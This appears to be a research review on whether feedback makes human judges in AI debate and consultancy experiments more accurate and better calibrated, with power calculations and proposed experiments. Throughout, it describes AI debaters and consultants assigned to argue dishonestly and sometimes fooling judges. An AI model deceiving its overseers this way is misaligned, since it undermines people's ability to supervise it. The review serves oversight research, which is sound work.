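In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person judged only one debate, so nothing they learned afterwards could affect their verdict. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words.

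Accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92), a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). In consultancy, accuracy did not really change (51.3% to 48.8%).

The 16-point rise probably overstates how much debate helps a novice. Unlike the others in the study, this group happened to start well below 50%, so its accuracy would have tended to rise towards 50% even if its members had guessed both before and after the debate. Two other groups read a debate alone before discussing it with others. Before that discussion, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, though neither rise was statistically significant after correction. Together, the three groups improved by roughly ten points.

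Even with no practice, more confident judges were more often correct. In a combined sample of people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those from people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Judges in Khan's static debates reached 94% at a similar cut-off, but the two confidence scales differ. Carro's ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", so a rating of 75 did not necessarily mean that the judge saw a 75% chance of being right.

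### Why the accuracies cannot be ranked

The studies differ so much that their accuracy figures make sense only alongside their own comparisons.

| Study | Feedback | Debates per judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | After every session | About 13 on average | 84% in human debates, 74% in human consultancies |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Immediately after every task | Varied, 50 or more for some | 71.7% with arguments, 73.3% with quotations only (about half of the questions) |
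| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Bonus shown after every question | Several rounds of questions | 72.2% with arguments, 74.8% with quotations only (first bonus scheme, abstentions not counted as correct) |
| Khan and colleagues | During initial training only | About 23 in the main test, after many in pilots | 88% in debates, 78% in consultancies |
| Rahman and colleagues | None mentioned | 8.8 on average | 63.2% before debate, 70.1% after |
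| Carro and colleagues | Could not affect the verdict | 1 | 41.3% before debate, 57.6% after |

Comparing accuracy across these studies doesn't show whether feedback harms judges or practice helps them, because the studies differed in other ways. Khan's judges did better without feedback than the New York University judges did with it, but Khan and colleagues had selected their judges and used GPT-4-Turbo instead of human debaters. Khan's judges, who had given more than 100 earlier verdicts, also did far better than Carro's novices. However, Khan's judges could rely on checked quotations from a story they knew nothing about, while about half of Carro's judges started with a false belief about the topic.

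Comparing improvements instead of final scores does not solve the problem, because the studies measured their baselines differently. Carro and Rahman measured the same people before and after a debate. Khan's 60% baseline came from different questions, and the judges in the one-turn and two-turn studies could consult the story even when they saw no arguments.

None of these six studies used the design needed to isolate the effect of feedback, in which researchers randomly assign similar judges to receive it or not, then show both groups the same debates.

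## Whether judges' accuracy and calibration improved with feedback

Nobody has measured whether correctness feedback makes debate judges more accurate or better calibrated. The New York University study by Michael and colleagues is the obvious source of non-randomised evidence, but it reports only pooled figures, not how accuracy changed as judges gained experience. Every judge in the study received feedback, so even a rise in accuracy with experience would not show that feedback was the cause.

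The study's records are public, as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, but nobody appears to have published an analysis of how the judges changed over time. Khan and colleagues instead used the records to fine-tune GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge, with 569 samples from the human debates. The model became more accurate when they trained it on the correct answers alone, and less accurate when they trained it to imitate the human judges' reasoning. Training on correct answers is a kind of correctness feedback, but people don't learn the way a model does in fine-tuning. The university group behind the original study also used a trained AI judge in its follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

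Two debate experiments from October 2026 also leave open whether feedback improves judging. Carro and colleagues gave each person only one debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave everyone a practice round with immediate feedback, then a single debate about who was guilty in a detective story. They varied the debaters' rhetorical tricks, such as jargon and padding, but not the feedback. Their 369 judges picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second. One practice round did not make the judges reliable, but it may still have helped, because the debates were unusually hard. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, and the innocent suspect in each story was one many readers had blamed.

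Some published before-and-after figures could be mistaken for evidence that judges learned from feedback. Rahman and colleagues report that debate improved Brier scores, but they compared judges' answers before and after reading a debate about the same claim. Learning from feedback would improve judgement on later claims.

### Why a rise over time would be hard to interpret

Judges in the 413 New York University sessions were right in 84% of human debates, the only format until June 2023, but their accuracy averaged 77% across the three conditions added later. Accuracy plotted by date across all sessions would therefore probably fall even if every judge's skill had stayed the same, so a learning curve would have to use human debates alone.

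The late additions also distort the comparison between debate and consultancy, though it is unclear in which direction. If judges were improving in general, consultancy benefited from their months of practice while the debate average includes their earliest attempts, so debate's real advantage would be larger than the measured ten points. The group feedback sessions would have had a similar effect, because participants mostly discussed consultancy and AI experts in them. But judges who were used to debates were still beginners at questioning a lone consultant, which would make debate's measured advantage too large.

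The participants also changed over the spring and summer as the researchers hired different people, and some worked much faster than others. If weak judges left or strong ones joined, average accuracy would rise without anyone learning. It could also stay flat while each judge improved, if beginners replaced experienced judges.

Comparing judges with their own earlier records would avoid this problem. Michael and colleagues did part of the work when they checked whether differences between judges could explain their main result. Their statistical model was

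log-odds of a correct verdict = baseline + effect of condition + judge's skill + judge's skill in that condition

The model treats each judge's skill as constant from February to August. Adding a term for the number of debates a judge had already completed would let it estimate learning, but that term would also pick up the effects of anything else that changed over those months, including the debaters.

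The debaters were learning from the same results as the judges. Honest debaters had plenty of room to improve, since they had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. If they improved, judges' accuracy would rise even if the judges had learned nothing. More skilled dishonest debaters would lower accuracy and could hide the judges' progress. In consultancy, dishonest experts already fooled judges 40% of the time with no opponent to expose them. If they became more skilled, consultancy would look worse in later sessions.

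Participants also learned about judging by debating. Someone who has defended a wrong answer knows how to choose quotes that leave out an inconvenient passage, and may notice when another debater does it. This would raise accuracy over time, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of feedback. Ordinary practice would bias the comparison the same way, and may explain the workers' improvement in the one-turn debate study.

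### What 154 debates can show

Even without these complications, the New York University data could reveal only a very large improvement. Suppose the 154 human debates divide into an early half and a late half of 77 each, and accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. That is about 62 correct verdicts followed by 68, a difference of six. Dividing the rise by its standard error gives

z = (0.88 − 0.80) ÷ √(2 × 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 77) ≈ 1.4

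The usual threshold for statistical significance is a z-score of 1.96. If judges had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 20.

If the true improvement were eight points, a study this size would have only about a 27% chance of finding a significant result. For an 80% chance, the number of debates needed in each half is

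n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 325

which makes 650 in total, more than four times as many as the researchers collected. Fitting a trend line to all the debates would use the data more efficiently than splitting them in two. If judges improved steadily, it would reduce the total to roughly 490. With 77 debates in each half, accuracy would have to rise from about 76% to 92% for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and 92% is about as well as Michael and colleagues think an ideal judge could do.

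A realistic gain is probably much smaller. In a third of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides. Feedback could plausibly teach judges to wait. But only about 24 verdicts were wrong, so correcting all eight of these early ones would have raised overall accuracy from 84% to about 90%. A four-point gain, like the one in the one-turn study, would be even harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 84% to 88% would take nearly 1,200 debates in each half.

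There is also too little data to draw a curve for each judge. The 19 participants each judged about eight human debates on average. A judge with a constant 84% chance of being right would get all eight right about a quarter of the time.

### Calibration is harder to measure

The judges' most serious calibration problem was at the top of the scale, where they were right 88% of the time when they claimed at least 95% confidence. If a judge with this problem gave 20 verdicts at 95% confidence, the chance of no errors would be 0.88²⁰, or about 8%, and the chance of exactly one would be 20 × 0.12 × 0.88¹⁹, or about 21%. This overconfident judge would therefore make at most one error 29% of the time, compared with 74% for a perfectly calibrated judge, so twenty verdicts with one error are only weak evidence that a judge has become better calibrated.

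The same arithmetic limits how much judges can learn about their own calibration. A judge who is 95% confident but right only 88% of the time would still get at least 19 of 20 such verdicts right nearly three times in ten. Most participants probably gave fewer than 20 confident verdicts in human debates during the whole study. A surprising loss might make them more careful, but they would need about 100 confident verdicts to tell reliably that they were overconfident.

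Researchers would need about 245 such verdicts from before the change and 245 from after it to show that a group of judges' accuracy on them had improved from 88% to 95%. Together, that is more than three times the number of human debates, including those where the judge was unsure.

A real improvement in calibration between the early and late halves of the debates would also be hard to distinguish from noise using expected calibration error (ECE). Even if judges were perfectly calibrated, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.08 in a half of 77 verdicts, assuming the verdicts fell evenly into five bins between 50% and 100%. The measured ECE for all 154 human debates was 0.11.

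Judges can also misunderstand feedback about confidence. During training, Khan and colleagues showed their judges the right answers and a score based on squared errors, which rewards honest probabilities. Many judges found the score confusing and decided the best strategy was to always report maximum confidence. The researchers removed the score and asked everyone to complete a one-to-two-hour calibration exercise from the forecasting site Metaculus. The judges were underconfident in the main test. The exercise may have contributed, but the researchers didn't publish a comparison of calibration before and after it.

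### Khan's experiments as a rough check

Khan and colleagues' series of experiments gives some idea of how practice without feedback affects judges. The judges saw correct answers only in the first week of training, for 24 easy questions about magazine articles. They then judged 24 hard questions without feedback in a selection phase before the series began.

| Start | Verdicts | What the researchers changed or tested |
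|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2023 | 567 | First test, with GPT-4 debaters |
| 15 November | 152 | GPT-4-Turbo debaters, using the most persuasive of four drafts |
| 16 November | 170 | A prompt encouraging more conflict |
| 24 November | 336 | Debaters revised arguments after criticism; no consultancy |
| 30 November | 578 | Short arguments against long ones |
| 7 December | 318 | Equal total length for debate and consultancy |
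| 12 December | 241 | Interactive formats only |
| 20 December | 953 | Main test, using the most persuasive of 16 drafts |
| 10 January 2024 | 480 | Judges answered without a transcript |
| 12 January | 519 | Weaker debaters |

In static debates, judges' accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% up to and including the main test. It did not rise steadily, since it was 88% in the main test, below an earlier high of 92%. The debaters were also becoming more persuasive, which made verdicts more accurate in the researchers' tests with AI judges. If practice had also been improving the human judges substantially, accuracy should have risen. When Khan and colleagues pooled the main test with the seven earlier experiments, accuracy and calibration looked much the same as in the main test alone.

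This is weak evidence, however. Any of the changes between experiments could have cancelled out an improvement in judging. The researchers had to use new questions each time, and several experiments had only 16 questions, so a single question that every judge got wrong would have lowered accuracy by about six points, as much as the whole range between experiments. Chance variation in the verdicts could also have produced a range that wide. And judges may have learned most of what they could from practice in the 48 questions they answered before the series began.

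The final experiment suggests that the quality of the debaters mattered more than any gain from practice. Judges had the most experience by then, but their accuracy in debates was lower than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models. The debaters were GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, both weaker than GPT-4-Turbo. If practice did help, the weaker debaters reduced accuracy by more than the results show.

These results don't show how these judges would have performed if they had kept receiving feedback. At most, the flat results suggest that practice alone would not have explained any improvement under continued feedback.

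### An experiment that would measure the effect

To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers could prepare all the debates in advance, so that debaters could not improve during the study, and recruit judges who had never debated. They would first have everyone judge 20 debates without feedback. They would then randomly split the judges into two groups and give both the same 40 debates, telling only one group the correct answers. Both groups would then judge 20 new debates about unfamiliar stories, again without feedback. Because both groups would get the same practice, the difference in how much they improved from the first 20 debates to the last 20 would be the effect of feedback.

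Each debate should appear equally often in the early and late stages, in case some questions are harder than others. Khan and colleagues solved a similar problem with a Latin square, which rotates the pairing of questions and formats across judges. They also randomized whether the consultant was honest independently for each consultancy. If exactly half of each judge's consultants had been honest, a judge who had believed the first few might have become suspicious of the rest. Independent randomization would matter even more in a feedback experiment, where judges would know how many honest consultants they had already met.

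Judges in a randomised study would also need to work separately. At New York University, judges discussed debates with each other. In a randomised study, judges who received feedback would pass its benefits to the control group through such conversations.

Experimenters could tell a third group only what share of its verdicts were correct, not which ones. If its members became as well calibrated as those with full feedback, but no more accurate, that would mean feedback improves calibration mainly by teaching people how often they are right.

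Such a study would be affordable. Detecting a difference between 80% and 88% would take about 325 independent verdicts per group in the final stage. Verdicts by the same person are not fully independent, because some people judge better than others. Given the variation between judges that Michael and colleagues estimated for human debates, 20 verdicts from one person provide about as much information as 14 independent ones, so each group would need about 24 judges. If each judged 80 debates, the two groups would produce 3,840 verdicts, compared with the 6,476 that Khan and colleagues gathered. At the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid, and assuming similar working speeds, the judging would cost a little over $20,000. Detecting an effect half as large would take roughly four times as many judges.

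The main measure of calibration should be the Brier score across all final verdicts. Looking only at verdicts with at least 95% confidence could be misleading, because feedback may change which verdicts reach that level. A judge who learns to reserve such high confidence for the easiest debates will look better calibrated at that level, even if their confidence in harder debates is no more accurate than before.

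## What judges learned: general scepticism or signs of particular debaters

If feedback makes judges more accurate, how long the improvement lasts depends on what they learned. They might get better at reading evidence, for example by checking whether a quotation bears on the question. They might become more sceptical of all debaters and demand more proof. Or they might learn the habits of particular debaters, such as a colleague who dodges questions when lying. Better reading should help with any debater, but knowing a colleague's habits won't help after that colleague leaves.

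Nobody has measured these three kinds of learning separately in debate judges, but the New York University results offer some clues, mainly in how judges treated honest and dishonest consultants.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A judge in a consultancy has to decide whether to believe one expert. Signal detection theory describes such decisions with two numbers. It assumes that honest consultants' cases look stronger on average than dishonest ones, that the two kinds overlap, and that the judge believes any case above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of their spread. It indicates how well the judge can tell honest from dishonest consultants. The criterion, c, is the position of the judge's threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

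d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of honest consultants the judge believes, and F is the share of dishonest consultants the judge believes. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A judge with a positive c leans towards distrust, and one with a negative c towards trust.

General scepticism raises c, the judge's threshold for accepting a claim, but doesn't change d′, the judge's ability to distinguish true claims from false ones. Reading evidence better and learning the signs of particular debaters both raise d′, so it can't be used to distinguish between them unless the debaters change.

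*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI models that check other models' work. A long, rigorous-looking series of steps might make an overseer gullible, lowering its sensitivity. Or it might make the overseer too suspicious, so it rejects more correct work without becoming worse at telling correct work from incorrect work.

### Trust in human consultants and in GPT-4

Michael and colleagues report that dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time. Judges were right in 74% of all human consultancies, so if half of the consultants were honest, judges must have believed honest consultants about 88% of the time. If the honest share was between 45% and 55%, that rate would be between 85% and 91%.

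With GPT-4, judges believed dishonest consultants only 13% of the time, but they also believed fewer of the honest ones.

| Consultant | Honest ones believed | Dishonest ones believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 88% | 40% | 1.4 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 13% | 1.8 | +0.24 |

Judges leaned towards trusting people and distrusting GPT-4. The gap in c is 0.70, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.1, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in d′ is 0.34, with an interval of about −0.5 to 1.2, so judges may have been no better at telling when GPT-4 was lying than when a person was. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat sessions with the same judge as independent.

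Michael and colleagues suggest that when GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer, it often revealed this by lying clumsily or giving good arguments for the other side. An honest GPT-4 consultant told no lies for the judge to catch, so the judge might never be sure it was honest. This pattern would be expected if judges had learned GPT-4's weaknesses and were looking for them.

But the numbers would be much the same if judges had learned nothing about GPT-4. A clumsy lie may be obvious to someone who has never seen the model, and judges may have arrived expecting an AI to be unreliable.

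Judges could have produced both values of c while applying the same standard of proof to both kinds of consultant, because c is measured from the midpoint between honest and dishonest cases, and that midpoint moves when the consultant changes. If the threshold and the spread were the same for both, GPT-4's honest cases were about 0.5 units weaker than human consultants' honest cases, and its dishonest cases were about 0.9 units weaker. That is plausible, since GPT-4 consultants supplied 169 characters of new quotations per round and human consultants supplied 402.

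### How much scepticism alone could help

Feedback could easily make judges more suspicious of consultants, because most of their mistakes with human consultants came from believing a dishonest one. The table shows what would happen if their criterion changed while their sensitivity stayed at 1.43. The first row is observed and the others are calculated.

| Criterion | Honest ones believed | Dishonest ones believed | Accuracy |
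|---|---|---|---|
| −0.46 | 88% | 40% | 74% |
| 0 | 76% | 24% | 76% |
| +0.46 | 60% | 12% | 74% |
| +1.00 | 39% | 4% | 67% |

The best criterion would have raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. With a stricter one, judges would lose more accuracy by rejecting honest consultants than they would gain by catching dishonest ones. A large improvement in consultancy would therefore require better sensitivity.

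Scepticism can help more when a judge is very gullible. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael recalled that the AI judge in an earlier study of consultancy believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time when half the consultants are dishonest. Michael's group therefore trained a better-calibrated AI judge for its follow-up study.

The right amount of scepticism also depends on how common dishonesty is. Michael and colleagues note that an AI system trained with human feedback may be right more than half the time, unlike their consultants. If 90% of consultants were honest, a judge who kept the criterion that works best at 50% would be right 76% of the time, while one who believed everybody would be right 90%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a real case in which people trusted an AI adviser too little, in a task where they had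 to detect deception. The adviser was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so they would have done better by accepting more of its advice.

### Why scepticism matters less in a debate

A debate judge has to choose between two speakers, and doubting both equally does not favour either. Suppose a judge starts at 50% confidence in each answer. The honest debater's case alone would raise the judge's confidence in the correct answer to 88%, and the dishonest debater's case alone would raise confidence in the wrong answer to 73%. After hearing both, the judge is 73% confident in the correct answer. A sceptic who gives each case half as much weight (measured in log-odds) reaches the same verdict with 62% confidence.

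A sceptical judge may also ask for more rounds, which could bring out new evidence and improve the verdict. Judges already seem to have demanded more proof from lone consultants than from debaters. They saw an average of 5.8% of the story in human consultancies and 3.5% in human debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges have little reason to believe a consultant's claims without quotations, whereas a debater's claim becomes more credible if the opponent cannot refute it.

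*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* makes a similar point about AI judges. Comparing two sides should correct for a judge who scores every speaker too high or too low. The researchers tested "double consultancy" to separate this benefit from the benefit of refutation. In double consultancy, the judge reads the arguments for both answers together, but neither expert has seen the other's. Any improvement in a real debate over double consultancy should come from the experts' replies to each other.

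Signal detection theory predicts how much comparison alone should help. If a judge can assess each of two speakers with sensitivity d′, and their cases provide independent evidence, the judge should choose correctly with probability

Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a distance back into a share. For the human consultants' d′ of 1.43, the prediction is 84%, the same as the judges' actual accuracy in human debates. So the whole advantage of debate over consultancy could have come from hearing both sides, even if the judges had no special skill at following an argument between them.

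The match may be a coincidence, though, because the uncertainty in d′ means the prediction could be anywhere from about 73% to 92%. Each debater also had only half as much space per round as a consultant, and the two debaters' cases were not independent, since they replied to each other. For GPT-4, the same formula predicts 89% accuracy in debates, but judges were right only 78% of the time.

Scepticism can still change a verdict when one answer seems to need less proof than the other. In the debate about the two doctors' specialities, the judge felt able to "default" to "unknown" once the case for "blood, brain" looked weak. A judge with a higher standard of proof would choose such default answers more often, whether or not they were correct.

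Judges must also decide how much to infer when a debater doesn't refute a claim. A cautious judge could accept only claims that a debater had proved. Michael and colleagues point out that this gives up some of debate's power, because an opponent's failure to refute a claim is also evidence for it. They expect judges to rely on such failures more as they learn how skilled the debaters are. That knowledge would be specific to those debaters and could mislead a judge who moved on to weaker ones. GPT-4, for instance, often failed to engage with its opponent's arguments, so its failure to refute a claim was little evidence that the claim was true.

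### Advice from the feedback sessions

Michael and colleagues published the advice from their feedback sessions. Most of it concerns consultancy and GPT-4. The last column of the table is a guess about whether each piece of advice would work elsewhere, since nobody has tested this.

| Advice to judges | Learned from | Would it work with other experts? |
|---|---|---|
| Press for plenty of evidence and ask for longer versions of quotations | People | Probably, if software checks the quotations |
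| Ask for passages the consultant has not covered, even chosen at random | People | Probably, for the same reason |
| Describe how the other answer might be right, and make the consultant disprove it | People | Probably |
| Do not believe someone just because they engage with you | People | Probably |
| Ask for a summary of the whole story, which may reveal the correct answer | GPT-4 | Only if the expert is careless |
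| Ask about the other answer | GPT-4 | Not reliably with people |
| Treat few or irrelevant quotations as a sign of dishonesty | GPT-4 | Only if the expert lies badly |

The advice to ask for the other side's evidence is the clearest example of a debater-specific cue. The group found that GPT-4 often revealed its dishonesty when judges did this, but warned that it might not work on human consultants. A dishonest person could claim that no such evidence existed, or offer only weak evidence.

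Most of the advice on the list is about extracting more information, which would improve sensitivity, and none of it is simply to believe people less. Some of the advice for GPT-4 also has a general basis. For example, irrelevant quotations are weak evidence whoever supplies them, but judges need experience with a particular expert to learn whether they are also a sign of lying.

A consultancy about the story "Muck Man" shows how well the general advice can work. The question was about the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person whose body doctors have adapted to another planet. The dishonest consultant argued for superhuman powers, and at one point the judge was 75% convinced. But the judge kept asking for the text between the quoted passages. When the consultant skipped a few words, the judge demanded them and learned that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. After nine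 speeches from the consultant, the judge put 90% on the correct answer, which was about efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. Michael and colleagues describe this success as atypical.

The same approach failed in the human consultancy about Pashkov, the Soviet spy. The judge asked for the beginning and end of the story, as the group's advice recommends, and also asked what a debater for the other answer would quote. The consultant readily mentioned the Cubans' arrest, called it a tough sell, and still won. When another judge asked a GPT-4 consultant to argue against its own answer, it made only a weak case. This time the consultant was honest, and the judge correctly ended up 99% confident in its answer.

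The sessions may have quickly made cues for spotting dishonest human consultants outdated. Participants took turns as judges and experts, and the published advice includes tips for dishonest consultants as well as for judges. Someone who learned in a meeting how judges caught liars could avoid the same mistakes in their next consultancy. GPT-4 had no memory of earlier sessions, so a trick that exposed it once could keep working unless the researchers changed its instructions. Judges therefore had a better chance of learning lasting cues for GPT-4 than for their colleagues. For the same reason, accuracy with GPT-4 could overstate how well judges would handle an AI system trained to beat them.

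### The norm against lies

The judges' habit of penalising obvious lies is a general rule, because it applies to every debater. It differs from general scepticism in that judges penalise a particular act and can still trust debaters they have not caught lying.

The rule works only if lying is a good sign that a debater has the wrong answer. However, dishonest debaters sometimes persuaded the judge that an accurate statement was a lie.

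In one debate, the judge had to decide whether Perat, an enemy official who can read minds, trusted a woman called Evelyn or manipulated her. The correct answer was that he trusted her because she had fooled him. When the dishonest debater argued that Perat had made Evelyn shoot her father, the honest debater lied, inventing a different woman as the killer. The judge at first believed this and moved to 75% on the correct answer. The dishonest debater then quoted passages suggesting that only Perat and Evelyn had been on the balcony, and the judge finished at 99% on the wrong answer. The judge reasoned sensibly, but the lie had made the wrong answer look better supported.

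Michael and colleagues expect the norm to become more useful as debaters improve, because skilled honest debaters should make fewer mistakes and have less reason to lie. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael proposed that judges could go further and accept arguments only from debaters who follow agreed rules of good faith, which the opponent would help enforce. A judge could apply these rules to an unfamiliar debater, but a clever debater might learn to mislead the judge while following them.

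### Differences between judges

Judges' success with GPT-4 consultants varied widely, possibly because only some judges had discovered GPT-4's weaknesses. Michael and colleagues' statistical model allows a comparison with the other conditions.

| Condition | One standard deviation below typical | Typical judge | One standard deviation above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | 60% | 75% | 86% |
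| AI debate | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| AI consultancy | 52% | 86% | 97% |

With only about four AI consultancies per participant, these figures are very uncertain. A judge with a constant 80% chance of being right would get all four correct 41% of the time and two or fewer 18% of the time.

Some of the variation may also be unrelated to feedback. Khan and colleagues had stopped giving feedback before their main test, yet their judges also varied much more with dishonest consultants than with honest ones or in debates. Questioning a dishonest consultant may be hard because, when no contrary evidence appears, the judge cannot easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Persistent judges may do better from the start.

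In a survey partway through those experiments, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. If so, they paid more attention to the evidence than to the debaters' manner, although people do not always know what persuaded them.

Anyone could check the public records from Michael and colleagues for signs that judges learned cues specific to GPT-4. If judges who did well with GPT-4 consultants also did well in GPT-4 debates, but not with human consultants, that would suggest they had learned something about the model. But each judge had so few sessions that only a very strong pattern would stand out.

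### Mistakes that feedback did not eliminate

Judges kept making some mistakes even though they learned the correct answer every time. Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes, sometimes several for one mistake. The percentages below are shares of about 24 mistaken debate verdicts and 25 mistaken consultancy verdicts.

| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
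|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument for the correct answer | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest expert appealed to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Judge changed sides and stopped at once | 8% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

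The judges' most common mistake in debates was overlooking a clear argument in the transcript. Learning to spot a particular debater's tricks would not have helped with this, and general scepticism would not have helped much unless it made them read more carefully.

Stopping too early should be easier to correct, because the lesson is simple and applies to every debate. One judge had evidently learned it but still stopped a debate about a story called "The Avenger" after one round, with 70% on the wrong answer and before the honest debater could reply. The judge remarked that they would not normally change their mind so soon but expected no follow-up. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the first one and after any change of side, or rewarding correct verdicts more. Requiring extra rounds would prevent these mistakes even if judges never learned to avoid them.

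Judges reading too much into a debater's superficial behaviour contributed to only about three mistaken debate verdicts. Feedback can also encourage this kind of mistake. A judge who correctly guesses that a hesitant debater is lying may conclude that hesitation is a reliable sign of lying, when the guess was just lucky.

Michael and colleagues pooled mistakes from the whole study, so the table does not show whether feedback reduced any of these errors. Most of the early stopping, for example, could have happened in the first few weeks.

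### A test with unfamiliar debaters

The randomised experiment described earlier would show whether feedback improves judging. To find out what judges had learned, researchers could add debaters the judges had never met, much as lie-detection researchers ask whether training works with new speakers.

One group of judges would practise with feedback on consultancies by one AI model, and a second group on consultancies by another. Both groups would then judge both models on new stories, without feedback. A third group would practise without learning the answers. Half of the consultants would be honest, so that researchers could calculate d′ and c for each group and model. The possible results would look quite different:

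| What feedback taught | With the familiar model | With the unfamiliar model |
|---|---|---|
| Better reading of evidence | d′ rises | d′ rises by a similar amount |
| General scepticism | c rises, d′ unchanged | c rises, d′ unchanged |
| Debater-specific cues | d′ rises | d′ rises little or even falls |

Training the two groups on different models matters because one model's lies may be easier to catch than the other's. If both groups catch the same model more easily, the difference lies in the model. If each group does better than the other on the model it practised with, the judges have learned cues specific to that model.

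Suppose practising with a model raised d′ by 0.5 more for that model than for the other, equivalent to about seven percentage points of accuracy for a judge who starts at 76%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 240 verdicts from each group on each model, or roughly 950 in total, plus the third group's verdicts. They would need somewhat more to allow for unusually easy or hard questions.

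The judges should also see some two-sided debates at the end, because a cue that works in consultancy may add little when an opponent is already pointing out the lies. The final experiment by Khan and colleagues, which used weaker and unfamiliar debaters, came close to this kind of test. Accuracy fell. Judges may have depended on cues from GPT-4, but the debaters' weaker arguments could also explain the drop.

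Carro and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer, asking whether a debate about one claim helped people judge a related claim. Accuracy afterwards was 58.4%, not significantly above chance. Their participants could carry over beliefs about the topic, such as whether supersonic airliners ever existed. A test of judging skill should use unrelated stories, so that judges can benefit only from knowing how to judge.

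A stricter test would reverse a cue. Researchers could train judges on a model that quotes little when it lies, then test them on one told to quote a lot when lying and little when honest. Judges who check what the quotations prove should still do fairly well, but those who have learned only to count them should do worse than judges who had no feedback.

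## Feedback training in lie detection, forecasting and reliance on AI advice

No debate study has isolated the effect of correctness feedback, but psychologists have run controlled experiments on related skills. They have told people whether a speaker was lying, shown forecasters how their confidence compared with their accuracy, and let people learn how far to trust an AI's stated confidence. Feedback barely helped in some of these experiments and worked within minutes in others.

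### Telling lies from truths

Untrained people are right about 54% of the time when they judge whether a stranger is lying. They tend to believe what they hear, recognising about 61% of true statements but only 48% of lies. These figures come from earlier reviews that Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) cite in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, a meta-analysis of lie-detection training.

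Hauch and colleagues combined 30 experiments, with 3,614 participants, that compared trained and untrained groups. Participants judged about 20 statements on average. Training raised accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people. The benefit depended heavily on the kind of training.

| Training | Experiments | Gain in standard deviations | Untrained people whom the average trained person beats |
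|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alone | 4 | 0.19 | 57% |
| Signs in the face, body or voice | 10 | 0.28 | 61% |
| A combination of methods | 9 | 0.34 | 63% |
| Signs in what the speaker says | 7 | 0.65 | 74% |

"Feedback alone" is the closest equivalent of correctness feedback, because participants learned only whether each statement was true. Its small average gain comes mostly from one experiment, reported in *Learning to detect deception from three communication channels* (Zuckerman, Koestner and Colella, 1985). The researchers played a videotape of people lying and telling the truth. Some participants saw only the faces, some heard only the speech, and some had both. In each condition, the researchers told one group which messages were lies and gave a control group no feedback.

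The groups that received feedback were more accurate than the control groups. When participants could hear the speech, this lead grew as the test went on. Practice alone cannot explain the growth, because the control groups watched the same tape. The lead did not grow when participants saw only faces, and Zuckerman and colleagues suggest that faces gave them too few signs to learn from.

When Hauch and colleagues left this experiment out as an outlier, the average gain from feedback alone fell to 0.06 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. They think feedback does little by itself because it tells people they were wrong but not what they should have noticed. Someone who learns that they believed a fluent liar, for example, could conclude that fluency is suspicious, that the story lacked detail, or that they had been unlucky.

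Three experiments added feedback to instruction about signs of lying. The gains were 0.49, 0.54 and 1.50 standard deviations, too varied for Hauch and colleagues to average. The New York University feedback sessions resembled this combination, so the judges there may have learned more than the results for feedback alone suggest. However, nobody had tested the advice they drew up.

Feedback can also make people surer of mistaken beliefs. *Hiding and Detecting Deception*, a National Academies Press review, describes research in which people who received feedback kept their theories about how liars behave, picked out evidence that supported their first judgement, and became more confident in wrong judgements.

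### Whether training makes people more suspicious

Eleven of the experiments in the meta-analysis scored lies and truths separately. Training improved the detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations and the recognition of truths by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. If training had only made people more sceptical, they would have rejected more true statements too, so they probably became somewhat better at telling lies from truths.

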